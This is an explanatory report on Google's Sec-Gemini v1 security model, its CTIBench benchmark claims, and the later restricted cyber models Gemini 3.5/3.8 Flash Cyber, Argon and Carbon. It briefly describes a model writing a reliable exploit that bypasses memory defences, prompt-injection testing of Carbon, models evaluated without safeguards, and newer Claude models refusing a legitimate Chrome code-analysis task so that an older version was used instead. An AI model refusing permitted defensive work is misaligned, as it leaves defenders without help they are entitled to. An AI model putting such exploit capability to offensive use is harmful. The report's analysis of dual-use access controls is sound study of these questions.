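# Sec-Gemini v1: Google's experimental cybersecurity model and the dual-use question

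## April 2025: what Google announced and how the model was meant to work

Sec-Gemini v1 is an experimental AI model for cybersecurity analysts, the people who protect an organisation's computers and investigate break-ins. Google announced it on 4 April 2025 and offered it free to selected researchers. It combined Gemini, Google's family of large language models, with the company's own data on attackers and software flaws. A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language; ChatGPT is the best-known example. Google described Sec-Gemini v1 in a short blog post that did not explain most of its design.

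### What a security analyst does

Much of an analyst's work starts after an intruder has got in. Computers write logs, line-by-line records of logins, file accesses and network connections, and the analyst uses them to reconstruct how the intruder entered and what happened next. In *Autonomous Timeline Analysis and Threat Hunting*, a conference talk about a later Google tool, Kantchelian, van Dantzig and Kramer (2025) put the volume at hundreds of millions of log records of hundreds of types. A difficult case can take weeks. The analyst wants to find the root cause, which is what first let the intruder in. It may be a stolen password or a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. The code or procedure that uses a vulnerability is called an exploit.

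It also helps to know who the intruder was, because groups that break into networks tend to reuse their tools and habits. An analyst who recognises one group's methods in the logs has a good idea where else to look. Security firms collect and organise information about attackers, their methods and the flaws they exploit, and call it threat intelligence. Google has a large stock of it. Its Mandiant unit, which it bought in 2022, investigates break-ins for clients, and Google Cloud says Mandiant's 2026 annual report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations. According to SecurityWeek, the Google Threat Intelligence (GTI) service combines Mandiant's findings with signals from the devices and email that Google can observe, and with the malware database of VirusTotal, Google's scanning service for suspicious files.

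Then the analyst has to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, since few organisations can fix everything at once. Two public references help with this. CVE is a catalogue that gives each known vulnerability an identifier and a description, and CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) classifies the types of weakness that cause vulnerabilities. For example, Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, has the identifier CVE-2014-0160. Its weakness type is "out-of-bounds read", because the program could send back memory from beyond the end of the data it should have sent. Google also runs OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. An entry in a vulnerability database describes the flaw and the versions it affects, but usually not which groups are currently exploiting it, which can affect whether the repair can wait.

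### The announcement

In *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model*, Bursztein and Tishchenko (2025) wrote that the model combines Gemini's general abilities with "near real-time cybersecurity knowledge and tooling". Elie Bursztein is a security research lead at Google, and Marianna Tishchenko was the model's product manager. They said the combination did especially well at finding the root cause of an incident, analysing threats, and understanding the impact of a vulnerability. They listed the data sources as GTI, OSV and unnamed "other key data sources", and credited them for the model's lead over its rivals on two benchmarks. They hoped such AI would help defenders, who must guard against every flaw while an attacker needs only one.

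In an interview the following week, Tishchenko gave a more modest motive, which was to relieve security staff of work that is "pretty time-consuming and manual and toilsome", according to CyberScoop's *Google hopes its experimental AI model can unearth new security use cases*. When the reporter asked whether Google expected staff to use the model during a live incident, Bursztein answered, "we are as curious as you to know that."

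The announcement listed incident root-cause analysis first among the model's strengths, but neither of the two benchmarks has a model investigate an incident. One is a multiple-choice test of threat-intelligence knowledge. The other has "root cause" in its name, but there the phrase means the type of weakness behind a vulnerability. The model reads a description of a flaw and picks the matching CWE entry. Working out from a company's logs how somebody got into its network is a different and much longer job, and the announcement offered no measurement of it.

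### The Salt Typhoon example

In the announcement, Google demonstrated the model on two related questions about Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that TechRepublic's *Google's Sec-Gemini v1 Takes on Hackers & Outperforms Rivals by 11%* (2025) describes as linked to China.

The model first has to recognise that the two words name a threat actor, meaning a person or group behind attacks. Bursztein and Tishchenko remarked that not all models managed this. Sec-Gemini v1 recognised the name and gave a full description of the group. Google attributed the description to the model's connection with Mandiant's data.

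The user then asked about the vulnerabilities mentioned in this description. The model gave technical details of each, which Google attributed to OSV, and then used Mandiant's data again to relate them to threat actors. An analyst who started with only a name would now have a profile of the group, details of the vulnerabilities it mentions, and some idea of how attackers use them.

An analyst with access to the same databases could do all of this by hand, by looking up the group in one service, copying out the CVE identifiers, searching for each of them in another service, and returning to the first to see which groups had used them. The model does the copying and cross-checking in one conversation. Casey Ellis, chief technology officer of the security company Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that pairing the two sources could cut the time analysts spend "piecing together disparate data sources".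 Ellis also warned employers against treating such a tool as a replacement for their security staff.

The example is weak evidence because Google chose it and did not report how often the model got such questions wrong. The early press coverage did not test it either; Naraine's *Google Pushing 'Sec-Gemini' AI Model for Threat-Intel Workflows* took the demonstration and the benchmark leads from Google. OSV covers open-source software, but attackers often get in through commercial products such as routers and mail servers. Details of a flaw in one of those products would have to come from another source, presumably GTI or one that Google did not name.

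### Grounding, and why memory is not enough

A language model on its own answers from its training data, which ends on some date, so it lacks information about later events unless someone supplies it. For example, the name Salt Typhoon became widely known only in the autumn of 2024, when newspapers reported that the group had broken into American telephone companies. A model whose training data ended that summer could easily treat "Salt Typhoon" as the name of a storm. When a model lacks a fact, it often produces a plausible invention, such as a CVE identifier that looks exactly like a real one, instead of indicating that the fact is missing. Researchers call this error hallucination.

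The common remedy is grounding, which means supplying a model with retrieved documents or data so that its answer does not rely only on what it learned in training. In a typical grounded system, software searches one or more databases for records that match the user's question, then gives the model the text of those records along with the question. Some systems let the model choose which database to query, read the result, and query again. When a record changes, the next answer can reflect the change without retraining. Google has used the same idea in one of its tools for programmers, which, according to SecurityBrief Asia, gives a coding model access to current documentation to reduce errors caused by outdated training data.

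Security work needs current data more than most fields do, because its facts go out of date within days. In the CyberScoop interview, Bursztein gave the example of a CVE entry that had changed in the past few days because a new patch had come out. He said Sec-Gemini v1 could take the patch into account and answer in "close to real time". An analyst relying on a model without such data might spend an afternoon working around a flaw that the manufacturer had already fixed.

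Retrieval may not fully explain how Sec-Gemini v1 worked. When asked about hallucination in the same interview, Bursztein spoke of constantly training the model on "very precise data" from Google's threat intelligence and other streams, which the team curated heavily. Taken literally, this describes changes to the model itself. The two methods are compatible and would probably serve different purposes. Further training can teach a model the field's vocabulary and how to classify flaws correctly, but it is a slow and unreliable way to teach it that a particular patch came out on Tuesday. A lookup is the more plausible mechanism for a fact like that. The announcement's word "tooling" fits this reading, as does the Salt Typhoon example, where Google traced each part of the answer to a particular database. This is still an inference, because Google has not said which facts the model retrieved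 and which it had learned.

A grounded model can still make errors, because the search may return the wrong record, the model may misread what it retrieves, or the record itself may be mistaken. Mistaken records are a particular risk in attribution, since the link between an intrusion and a named group is often an investigator's judgement. Bursztein told CyberScoop that "there is no one magic trick" and did not promise an end to hallucination.

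### What Google left out

In the announcement, Google did not state which version of Gemini Sec-Gemini v1 was built on, how large the model was or how it was trained. Google also reported no safety evaluation there, such as a test of whether the model would help someone plan an attack.

The missing version number matters because Google was releasing new Gemini models every few months, each better than the last at general reasoning. If Sec-Gemini v1 beat other models at a security test, the cause might have been Google's security data, further training, or a stronger base model. Bursztein and Tishchenko attributed the lead to the data. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing the version, because they would need to compare Sec-Gemini v1 with the same version of Gemini without the data.

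Later Google documents add little about how Sec-Gemini was built. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), from July of that year, lists products that incorporate Gemini or a custom version of it, among them the research assistant NotebookLM and the coding agent Jules. Sec-Gemini is not on the list, but the list is not presented as complete, so the omission does not show which model Sec-Gemini used. In September, Bursztein and Tishchenko (2025), in *Accelerating adoption of AI for cybersecurity at DEF CON 33*, still called Sec-Gemini experimental and mentioned a "next iteration", but gave no version, size or training method. The show notes of a Google podcast with Bursztein, *EP259 Why DeepMind Built a Security LLM Sec-Gemini* (2026), include the question of where the model is better than a general one, but name no base model. PyPI's *Sec-Gemini Python SDK*, the page for Google's software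 kit for connecting other programs to Sec-Gemini, explains how to supply an access key and run the examples but does not describe the model. A later release, PyPI's *Python SDK for Sec-Gemini*, has no description.

The most specific technical statement concerns a later system, a forensic agent that Google staff presented under the Sec-Gemini name in August 2025. The agent searches the logs of compromised machines on its own. Kantchelian and van Dantzig (2026) attribute its performance to a core that combines elaborate prompting (carefully written instructions to the model) with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and adjusts towards the attempts that score well. At least one Sec-Gemini system therefore involved special training, but this does not show that v1 did. Google had released v1 four months earlier and had described it as a source of answers for analysts.

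The safest reconstruction is that v1 was a Gemini model of unknown version that could consult GTI, OSV and other Google databases while answering. If Bursztein's remark was meant literally, it also had some further training on security data. Google itself said the model was connected to the databases, but we can only guess how the connection worked and how much the training mattered.

### Who could use it

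Google made the model free for research to "select organizations, institutions, professionals, and NGOs", who had to apply through an online form for its "Trusted Tester" programme. Tishchenko told CyberScoop that Google would run the work non-commercially with academic and non-governmental organisations. Bursztein expected the first group to number in the dozens. InfoQ's *Google's Cybersecurity Model Sec-Gemini Enables SecOps Workflows*, published within weeks of the launch, reported that the form had already closed because so many people had applied.

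Google gave collaboration as its reason for choosing testers. Bursztein and Tishchenko wrote that tilting the balance towards defenders would take close work with the whole security community. Bursztein wanted to learn from the testers how people would use the model, how good it was, and where it failed. A small group that reports back suits that purpose, and Ellis called the plan a smart way to gather feedback and build trust.

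The announcement did not mention misuse or the possibility that the model might be dual-use, that is, useful both for protecting systems and for attacking them. This may have seemed less pressing because Google had presented a tool that looks things up and explains them, and had not claimed that it could find new vulnerabilities or write exploits. But TechRepublic understood the model to explain how hackers might exploit a flaw as well as what was broken, which an attacker would also want to know. An attacker could also gain from asking what Mandiant knows about the attacker's own group. Selecting the testers would have kept most such people out, whatever Google's reason for doing it, but the published terms set no rules about which tasks a tester could give the model. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the restricted-access scheme that Google began in September 2026, limits dual-use work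 to named tasks such as authorised attack simulation and malware analysis, for defence and academic research.

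## The benchmark results and later tests, 2025 to 2026

Google's numerical evidence for Sec-Gemini v1 came from CTIBench, a benchmark that researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology released in 2024. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare models. Google reported scores on two of CTIBench's five tasks: CTI-MCQ, which tests knowledge of threat intelligence with multiple-choice questions, and CTI-RCM, which tests how well a model matches descriptions of flaws to CWE types.

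### How the two tests work

CTI-MCQ has 2,500 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024, *CTIBench*) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write questions about web pages they gave it. Most of the pages came from MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains CWE and a public catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK. The researchers then checked about 3,000 questions against the source pages, dropped those with more than one right option, and corrected wrong answer keys. The score is the percentage of right answers, so guessing would earn about 25%.

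The questions mostly test recall. Alam and colleagues suggested that this was why telling the models to reason before answering did not consistently raise their scores. All five models in their study failed the same 293 questions, which were about defensive measures and attackers' tools and techniques.

CTI-RCM uses 1,000 vulnerabilities reported in 2024 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue that links CVE entries to CWE types. The model must end its answer with one of more than 900 CWE identifiers, and the answer is correct only if that identifier matches the one in the database.

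Suppose a description reads, "The search form in ExampleShop 2.1 puts text from the user directly into a database query, which lets a remote attacker read customer records." The right answer is CWE-89, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands where the program expected ordinary text. A model might instead answer CWE-20, improper input validation. That also describes the flaw, because the form did not check its input, but the category is broader and the answer gets no more credit than a random one. The mention of customer records doesn't help, because it describes a consequence of the flaw rather than its type. To do well, a model has to know the classification in detail, including how specific the vulnerability database's labels usually are.

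OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best model in the 2024 study, with 71.0% on CTI-MCQ and 72.0% on CTI-RCM. Google's Gemini 1.5 scored 65.4% and 66.6%.

### The size of Google's lead

Bursztein and Tishchenko wrote that Sec-Gemini v1 beat other models by at least 11% on CTI-MCQ and at least 10.5% on CTI-RCM. They gave the scores in two bar charts. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a security model from Cisco, lists Sec-Gemini at 86.3% and 86.1%. These figures apparently came from Google, because Sec-Gemini was still in closed preview and is the only model in the table without an error margin.

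The rival models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral AI, according to DevX's *Google launches Sec-Gemini v1 for cybersecurity*. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was probably the closest on CTI-MCQ. It is the nearest general model in a later comparison by IBM.

When Google reported an "11%" lead for Sec-Gemini on CTI-MCQ, it almost certainly meant 11 percentage points rather than 11% more correct answers. Google Cloud's *Fueling AI Innovation in SecOps Products* reports that SecLM, which Google uses in its commercial security products, later scored 88.5% on the same test, "nearly 14 percentage points" above the next leading foundation model. That puts the next model at about 75%, a little over 11 points below Sec-Gemini. A relative lead of 11% would have required a rival at about 78%. If Google counted the same way on CTI-RCM, Sec-Gemini's best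 rival there scored about 75.6%.

Chance cannot explain Google's leads, which are several times the margin of error. For a model that answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the usual 95% margin is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 1.6 points either way for a score of 80% on 2,500 questions. On CTI-RCM, which has fewer questions, the margin for a score of 86% is about 2.2 points.

### Looking answers up

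The main weakness of the comparison is that Sec-Gemini may have had access to reference material that the other models lacked. Google credited Sec-Gemini's lead to its data and did not say in its announcement what the other models could consult. CTIBench's standard instructions supply no reference documents, so if Google used them unchanged for the other models, those models had to rely on what they learned in training.

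Being able to look up answers would help a great deal on these tests. The CTI-MCQ questions come mostly from public web pages, which a rival model with a search engine could also have read. For CTI-RCM, the National Vulnerability Database publishes the correct label next to each description. The test leaves out the CVE number, but a search for a phrase from the description could still find the entry. It is unknown whether Sec-Gemini ever found an answer this way. Because the questions come from public sources, both tests are also a poor measure of what Mandiant's private intelligence adds, which was a large part of what Google was offering.

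Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used *CTIConnect*, a benchmark they had earlier called CTIArena, to measure how much reference material can affect models' answers. They gave ten models a version of root-cause mapping. The models answered first from memory, then with ordinary retrieval from the reference databases, and finally with retrieval designed for the task, in which they restated the flaw in CWE's vocabulary before searching. The researchers scored the answers using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing answers.

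The average score was 0.10 from memory, 0.67 with ordinary retrieval and 0.97 with tailored retrieval. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.06, 0.65 and 0.96 under the same three conditions. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 0.91 with tailored retrieval, while GPT-5 scored 0.15 from memory. Comparing only those two results would give the misleading impression that Llama was much the better model.

These figures don't show how many points retrieval added to Sec-Gemini's score. The scores from memory are strangely low, given that GPT-4 got 72% on the CTIBench task of the same name, so the two groups must have chosen, worded or scored their questions differently. Sec-Gemini's best rival was also already at about 75%, which left much less room for improvement. Retrieval does not always help and is easy to do badly, so if it did produce Google's lead, Google's engineers had to implement it well.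 When the models had to identify attack techniques in a threat report, ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5's score from 0.83 to 0.74 because irrelevant entries ended up in its answers.

Other evidence also suggests that the data mattered. Google Cloud attributes SecLM's higher score to better retrieval and specialised data, both of which came out of the Sec-Gemini research. Kassianik and colleagues describe Sec-Gemini as a version of Gemini Flash, Google's smaller and faster line of models, with enhanced reasoning and live access to threat intelligence. They give no version number and do not explain how they knew this. If they were right, a stronger base model probably does not explain Sec-Gemini's lead. Google could have settled much of the question by giving the rival models the public MITRE pages.

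### IBM's CyberPal 2.0

A model can score high on CTI-RCM without a live database, however. Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models called CyberPal 2.0, described in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, an IBM Research paper that appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. The models are small by current standards, with between 4 and 20 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers started with public models and trained them on several hundred thousand security questions and answers. A larger model had first expanded many of the answers into step-by-step explanations, using web searches and formats that security experts had reviewed. These searches were part of preparing the training data, and the test prompt simply asked the finished model to reason its way to an answer.

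| Model | CTI-MCQ (%) | CTI-RCM (%) | Where the scores come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sec-Gemini v1 | 86.3 | 86.1 | Google, as listed by Kassianik and colleagues |
| CyberPal 2.0, 20 billion parameters | 75.71 | 87.40 | Levi and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20B, the model it started from | 64.57 | 68.95 | Levi and colleagues |
| CyberPal 2.0, 4 billion parameters | 69.70 | 81.15 | Levi and colleagues |
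| Qwen3-4B, a general model of the same size | 61.88 | 49.95 | Levi and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.35 | 72.45 | Levi and colleagues |
| GPT-4, in 2024 | 71.0 | 72.0 | Alam and colleagues |

The largest CyberPal model scored 1.3 points higher than Sec-Gemini on CTI-RCM but more than 10 points lower on CTI-MCQ, where it still ranked second. This is probably because the benchmarks test different abilities. A small model can learn to assign CWE labels from many examples, but CTI-MCQ requires thousands of separate facts, which a small model has little room to store and a database can easily supply.

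IBM's win on CTI-RCM is less certain than its ranking suggests. Levi and colleagues do not report running Sec-Gemini. They cite Google's announcement, note that access was limited, and write that they followed Google's evaluation protocol, so they probably reused the published scores. They also seem to have used more questions. A score of 81.15% is impossible on 1,000 questions marked right or wrong, and their breakdown by topic counts 1,995 CTI-RCM items under application security alone. They probably added a set of 2021 vulnerabilities that Alam and colleagues had used in a side experiment. Most models did slightly worse on those, so the addition may have slightly lowered IBM's score.

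Even if the questions were equally hard, chance could produce a gap of up to about 2.6 points between two such scores, twice IBM's lead. An appendix to the paper lists the same model at 84.7%, which would put it behind Sec-Gemini. That may be a typo, since 84.7 has the same digits as 87.4. The training data also came largely from public security databases, so some of it may have overlapped with the test. The researchers left one competing model out of the CTIBench comparison because its makers had derived training data from the benchmark.

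IBM also had an interest in the result. It sells security products, and the paper argues that many businesses need small models that run on their own machines because they cannot send sensitive data to an outside service, which is how Google offered its model. The result suggests that a small specialised model roughly matched Sec-Gemini's published score on CTI-RCM, but it does not show that the smaller model beat Sec-Gemini in a direct comparison.

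### The lack of an independent test

Nobody outside Google seems to have published results for Sec-Gemini v1 on either test. The developers of CAI, an open-source framework for security agents, said in April 2025 that they had not been able to test the model. The Cisco and IBM papers include no measurements of their own for it.

An outside test would be useful because scores depend heavily on how people run the benchmark. Levi and colleagues measured gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at 79.95% on CTI-RCM. Wizwand's *Root Cause Mapping on CTIBench RCM*, an automatically compiled leaderboard, lists the same model at 71.2% in January 2026. The gap of almost 9 points is nearly as large as the lead Google claimed on that test. The prompt, the settings and the choice of questions could all contribute to such a gap, and Google's announcement did not include its prompts or settings.

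It also did not show which questions Sec-Gemini got right. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench* publishes five other models' graded answers to each question. A similar record for Sec-Gemini could show whether its advantage lay in the ATT&CK questions. Alam and colleagues found that most models did worse on those than on the CWE questions, and pointed out that ATT&CK changes more often. A large advantage on the ATT&CK questions would suggest that it came from current data.

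The later scores of general models fit that explanation, at least for CTI-MCQ. Better reasoning does little for a model that has never learned which tool a particular group used. As of January 2026, GPT-5 leads Wizwand's *Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence Analysis on CTI-Bench* with 76.48%, only a point or two above the best rival in Google's comparison nine months earlier and about 10 points below Sec-Gemini. On CTI-RCM, Wizwand lists GPT-5 at 72.8%, behind a Cisco model with 8 billion parameters at 75.3%. General models became much more capable over this period, but their scores on these two tests hardly reflected it.

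### From test scores to an analyst's work

CTIBench includes a task closer to an analyst's job than the two Google reported. The model reads 50 reports about attacks, with the attackers' names removed, and has to work out which group was responsible for each. GPT-4 named the right group in 52% of cases and a plausible related group in another 34%. Google did not report a score for this task in its announcement, although it claimed threat analysis as one of the model's strengths.

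Later benchmarks have tried to correct some of CTIBench's faults. A fixed set of questions goes out of date, and once it is public, models can learn the answers in training. AthenaBench, a 2025 successor, draws new material from live sources such as ATT&CK and the National Vulnerability Database and removes duplicates, according to *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), a review of AI tools for police who respond to cyber incidents. AthenaBench also tests whether models can recommend defences against a described attack. The review cautions that a GPT model wrote most of those attack scenarios, with people checking them, and that the scenarios are too technical to represent what a first responder sees.

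The older tests remain in use. *MiST* (2026), a September paper on training language models for security, reports results on CTI-MCQ, CTI-RCM and four AthenaBench tasks. The older tests cost little to run and make it easy to compare a new model with earlier ones, which is a good reason to keep them even if they don't measure daily work well.

Chen, Feng and colleagues object in *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) that analysts rarely receive their tasks as multiple-choice questions. Their benchmark follows a real threat-intelligence team's work through three stages. The model sorts incoming articles by relevance, searches for more details, and drafts a report. The benchmark emphasizes how well the draft explains who was behind an incident and what caused it, because a model cannot answer those questions just by copying facts from a source.

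*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a July 2026 survey, reports that the test used 488 articles for sorting and 55 web addresses for the deeper search, and that none of the models reached the quality working analysts need. The survey contrasts this with an earlier study in which GPT-4o outscored human experts on structured knowledge questions, and concludes that a good benchmark score does not show that a model is ready for real work.

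That conclusion is reasonable, but CyberThreat-Eval is limited evidence for it. The tasks came from a single organisation, which did not publish all of its experts' criteria, and the models tested are older than the best ones available in December 2026. The survey also notes that the benchmark tested language models on their own, not agents, which can choose their own searches and use other software. A system with Sec-Gemini's databases might do considerably better at the search stage, which depends heavily on finding the right page.

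## From Sec-Gemini to restricted cyber models, July 2025 to December 2026

In the summer of 2025 Google gave the Sec-Gemini name to an agent that would automatically carry out the first forensic investigation after a break-in, as Walker announced in *A summer of security* (2025). Neither of Sec-Gemini's published benchmarks had measured incident investigation. A year later Google was releasing models for a different purpose, finding and repairing software flaws, and it restricted who could use them.

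### The forensic agent in Timesketch

The agent works with Timesketch, Google's open-source tool for reconstructing incidents from logs. Plaso, another open-source program, can first convert many kinds of logs into timestamped entries in a common format. Timesketch puts the entries on one timeline, where several investigators can search them, mark suspicious ones and add comments.

The agent reads these logs and flags individual records that belong to the attack. According to Kantchelian and colleagues, it also explains the flagged records and places them in the attack chain, the sequence from the intruder's first entry to lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others). It does not need signatures, the fixed patterns that conventional detection tools look for, such as the fingerprint of a known malicious file. Suppose an employee's account logs in at 3 a.m. from a new address, and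 two minutes later someone uses it to schedule a script to run every night. Administrators do both things for good reasons, and neither record would match a signature, but an investigator would want to look at the two together.

Google added a panel to Timesketch where analysts check the agent's findings and can continue the investigation themselves. The designers revised it several times after feedback from users.

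Kantchelian and colleagues tested the agent on data from 100 real compromised systems. In the talk's abstract, they claim "high recall and precision" but give no figures. Recall is the share of the attack's records that the agent found, and precision is the share of its flagged records that belonged to the attack. High precision is hard to achieve with logs of this size. Suppose 200 records out of 100 million belong to the attack. If an agent found all 200 but also flagged one in every 10,000 harmless records, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms and have a precision of about 2%.

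Recall matters more than precision for deciding how far to trust the agent, because missed records are harder to catch than false alarms. An analyst can check a flagged record by reading it and the entries around it, but has to search the rest of the timeline to find a missed one, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

### Use inside Google and present status

Google has said much about its own use of security agents but little about Sec-Gemini's part in it. In October 2025, *How Google Does It* (Chuvakin and Swierad, 2025) described agents that summarise security tickets and help judge whether code is malicious. Google's engineers were used to automation that followed fixed steps, and they hesitated to let software plan its own, so Google began with a chatbot inside their existing tools. The engineers used it steadily month after month, which Google took as a sign of growing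 trust. Each agent has a defined role with limits on what it may do, and Google was evaluating "quality" agents to check the work of the others.

Sec-Gemini appears in that article only in Swierad's job title, which covers both Sec-Gemini and AI for detecting and responding to attacks. The article mentions "initial forensic investigations" as a task for agents, and Walker had used almost the same words for the Timesketch agent, so Google may well have been using it internally. The topics for a January 2026 Google podcast with Bursztein included whether the company used Sec-Gemini internally, but the published notes don't include an answer.

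Sec-Gemini's status at the end of 2026 is unclear. Google does not seem to have announced a second version, a general release or a shutdown. Some of the research went into Google's commercial model SecLM. The software kit on PyPI has tests that contact a live Sec-Gemini server, so the service worked at some point, but Google may no longer run it.

### A change of plan in 2026

Earlier in 2026 Google had said it would not make a separate model for security. Francis DeSouza, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, told a company conference, "You shouldn't expect to see a cyber version that's different." According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*, DeSouza argued that general models had become good at everything, including security, and that customers would do better to give a strong general model the right tools and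 information about their own systems. Sec-Gemini v1 had taken much the same approach by connecting Gemini to Google's databases.

Google's competitors were already offering restricted cyber models. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos to a select group of technology firms, including Google, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5.4-Cyber with its own access programme. Google did the same within months. It has not explained the reversal, but in July Popa and Flynn (2026) wrote in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* that AI agents were beginning to find vulnerabilities faster than defenders could fix them. They also argued that defenders needed something cheaper than the large models.

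Popa and Flynn do not mention Sec-Gemini, and neither does Google's September announcement of the next cyber model. Both projects used OSV, the database of open-source vulnerabilities. Sec-Gemini v1 consulted it to answer questions, while the team behind the July model used it to pick out good examples of real flaws for training. This shared source does not show that one model came from the other.

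### Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber and CodeMender

Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber on 21 July 2026. It is a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a small, fast general model, further trained to find vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real, and write patches. It works through CodeMender, Google DeepMind's code security agent. CodeMender supplies the tools and procedure, and calls the model whenever it needs to read or reason about code.

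A large program has far more paths through its code than a model can examine in one attempt. CodeMender therefore calls the model several times, so that the calls can explore different paths, and combines the findings into one report. If each call has probability $p$ of finding a particular flaw, and the calls are independent, then the probability that at least one of $k$ calls finds it is $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p = 0.3$ and five calls, this is about 83%. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model that overlooks a flaw once is likely to overlook it again. Repeated calls also create more chances for false alarms, which makes the confirmation step important.

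On CyberGym, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, Google let CodeMender call the model up to five times for each final report, which the model's low cost makes practical. Google described the result as competitive with much larger models. The companies that made those models had measured the scores themselves, so the test conditions may have differed.

A test on V8 better shows whether the model keeps finding new issues. V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript in web pages, and attackers value flaws in it because a victim may only have to visit a page. With the same number of calls for each model, 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 distinct confirmed issues, ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. The special training helped, but the general model already had most of the ability. Neither of the other models caught ten of the 55 issues that 3.5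 Flash Cyber found.

Google ran the V8 test itself, and Opus 4.6 was not Anthropic's newest model. Popa and Flynn said they used an old version in a related test on changes to Chrome's code because later versions' safeguards made them refuse the task. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) points out that Google published no false-positive rates or figures for how often programmers accepted the patches. Without those numbers, a security team can't estimate how much checking the tool would require.

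The July announcement also included an example of the model's offensive ability. In two hours, Google's cloud security researchers used the model to find flaws in public interfaces that would let an outsider run code on Google's systems. The model also found a memory flaw in a sensitive service and wrote an exploit that worked every time. The exploit got past two standard defences, one that places parts of a program at unpredictable memory addresses and another that stops a program from running code in memory it can write to. Google's staff could use the exploit to prove that the flaw was serious, but an attacker with the same model could have used it to break in.

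Companies outside the pilot could apply to test CodeMender with ordinary Gemini models. According to TechRepublic, this preview sends selected pieces of code and test results to Google's servers, while the customer's machines build the program and check the exploits. Google says it does not upload whole repositories or train its models on customers' code.

### Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber

The next model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, arrived in September 2026 with the Fairwind Program. It scored 86.2% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE. With 1,500 test cases, chance could produce a gap of up to about 2.5 points between two equally good models, so the result is better read as a tie, though Google describes Mythos 5 as significantly larger. CyberGym covers only C and C++ code. On an internal test of complex programs in 20 languages, the Gemini model found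 more than 70% of the vulnerabilities.

It did less well at fixing security flaws. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that it succeeded on the first attempt 47.2% of the time on CWE-Bench, an outside test of this skill run by the company Collinear, compared with 47.8% for an unnamed leading model that costs much more. A patch has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else, and a programmer may need to understand a large part of the system to write one.

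Google wrote that it had prioritised fixing vulnerabilities over offensive skills such as exploitation. Its Chrome team found that the model produced 2.6 times as many correct patches as the best of the larger commercial models. Wiz, Google's cloud security company, reported that the model found 7.5 to 9.7% more weaknesses than leading rivals on a penetration test (an authorised attack to find weaknesses), for a fifth to a half of the cost. These results come from Google's own teams, but they are more informative than another multiple-choice score would be because they concern real work that the teams need done.

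### Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon

In the autumn Google returned to something closer to DeSouza's plan. It gave selected defenders a version of the general model Gemini 4 Argon without the cyber safeguards. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported on 1 October that these defenders would get it through Fairwind, while developers, businesses and consumers would have to wait. Google was still adjusting the safeguards for those users and was taking part in the US government's voluntary scheme for testing models before release.

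Argon scored 68% on CWE-Bench, tied for first place. If the test had not changed since September, repair had improved by about 20 points in a month. Argon also beat 3.8 Flash Cyber in Wiz's test of finding weaknesses in live web systems without seeing the source code. In a free scanning programme for public infrastructure, Wiz used Argon to find a critical flaw in software that hospitals around the world use. Earlier leading models had missed the flaw, which exposed sensitive personal information. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed it.

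Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called it Google's strongest model. In outside evaluations it scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software, and 71.0% on CWE-Bench. It scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can determine that a vulnerability is exploitable. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing*, notes that Google ran these evaluations without safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less than the scores suggest when the model refuses their requests.

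Carbon also resisted every attack in a test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read. The attacks had succeeded against Argon 0.7% of the time. Resistance matters especially for security agents, because they often read code or messages that an attacker wrote.

Google first gave Carbon to some cyber defenders and planned to extend access to more Fairwind partners before the wider release. On 10 November, 13 days after the announcement, it opened the model to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Thirteen days is enough to scan a large program and fix the worst flaws, but a hospital or an electricity company may need weeks to test a patch before installing it.

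### How the access rules changed

| Scheme | Who could get access | Main published conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sec-Gemini v1, April 2025 | Selected organisations, professionals and NGOs, through a request form | Research use | Bursztein and Tishchenko |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber pilot, July 2026 | Governments and trusted partners | Use through CodeMender only | Popa and Flynn |
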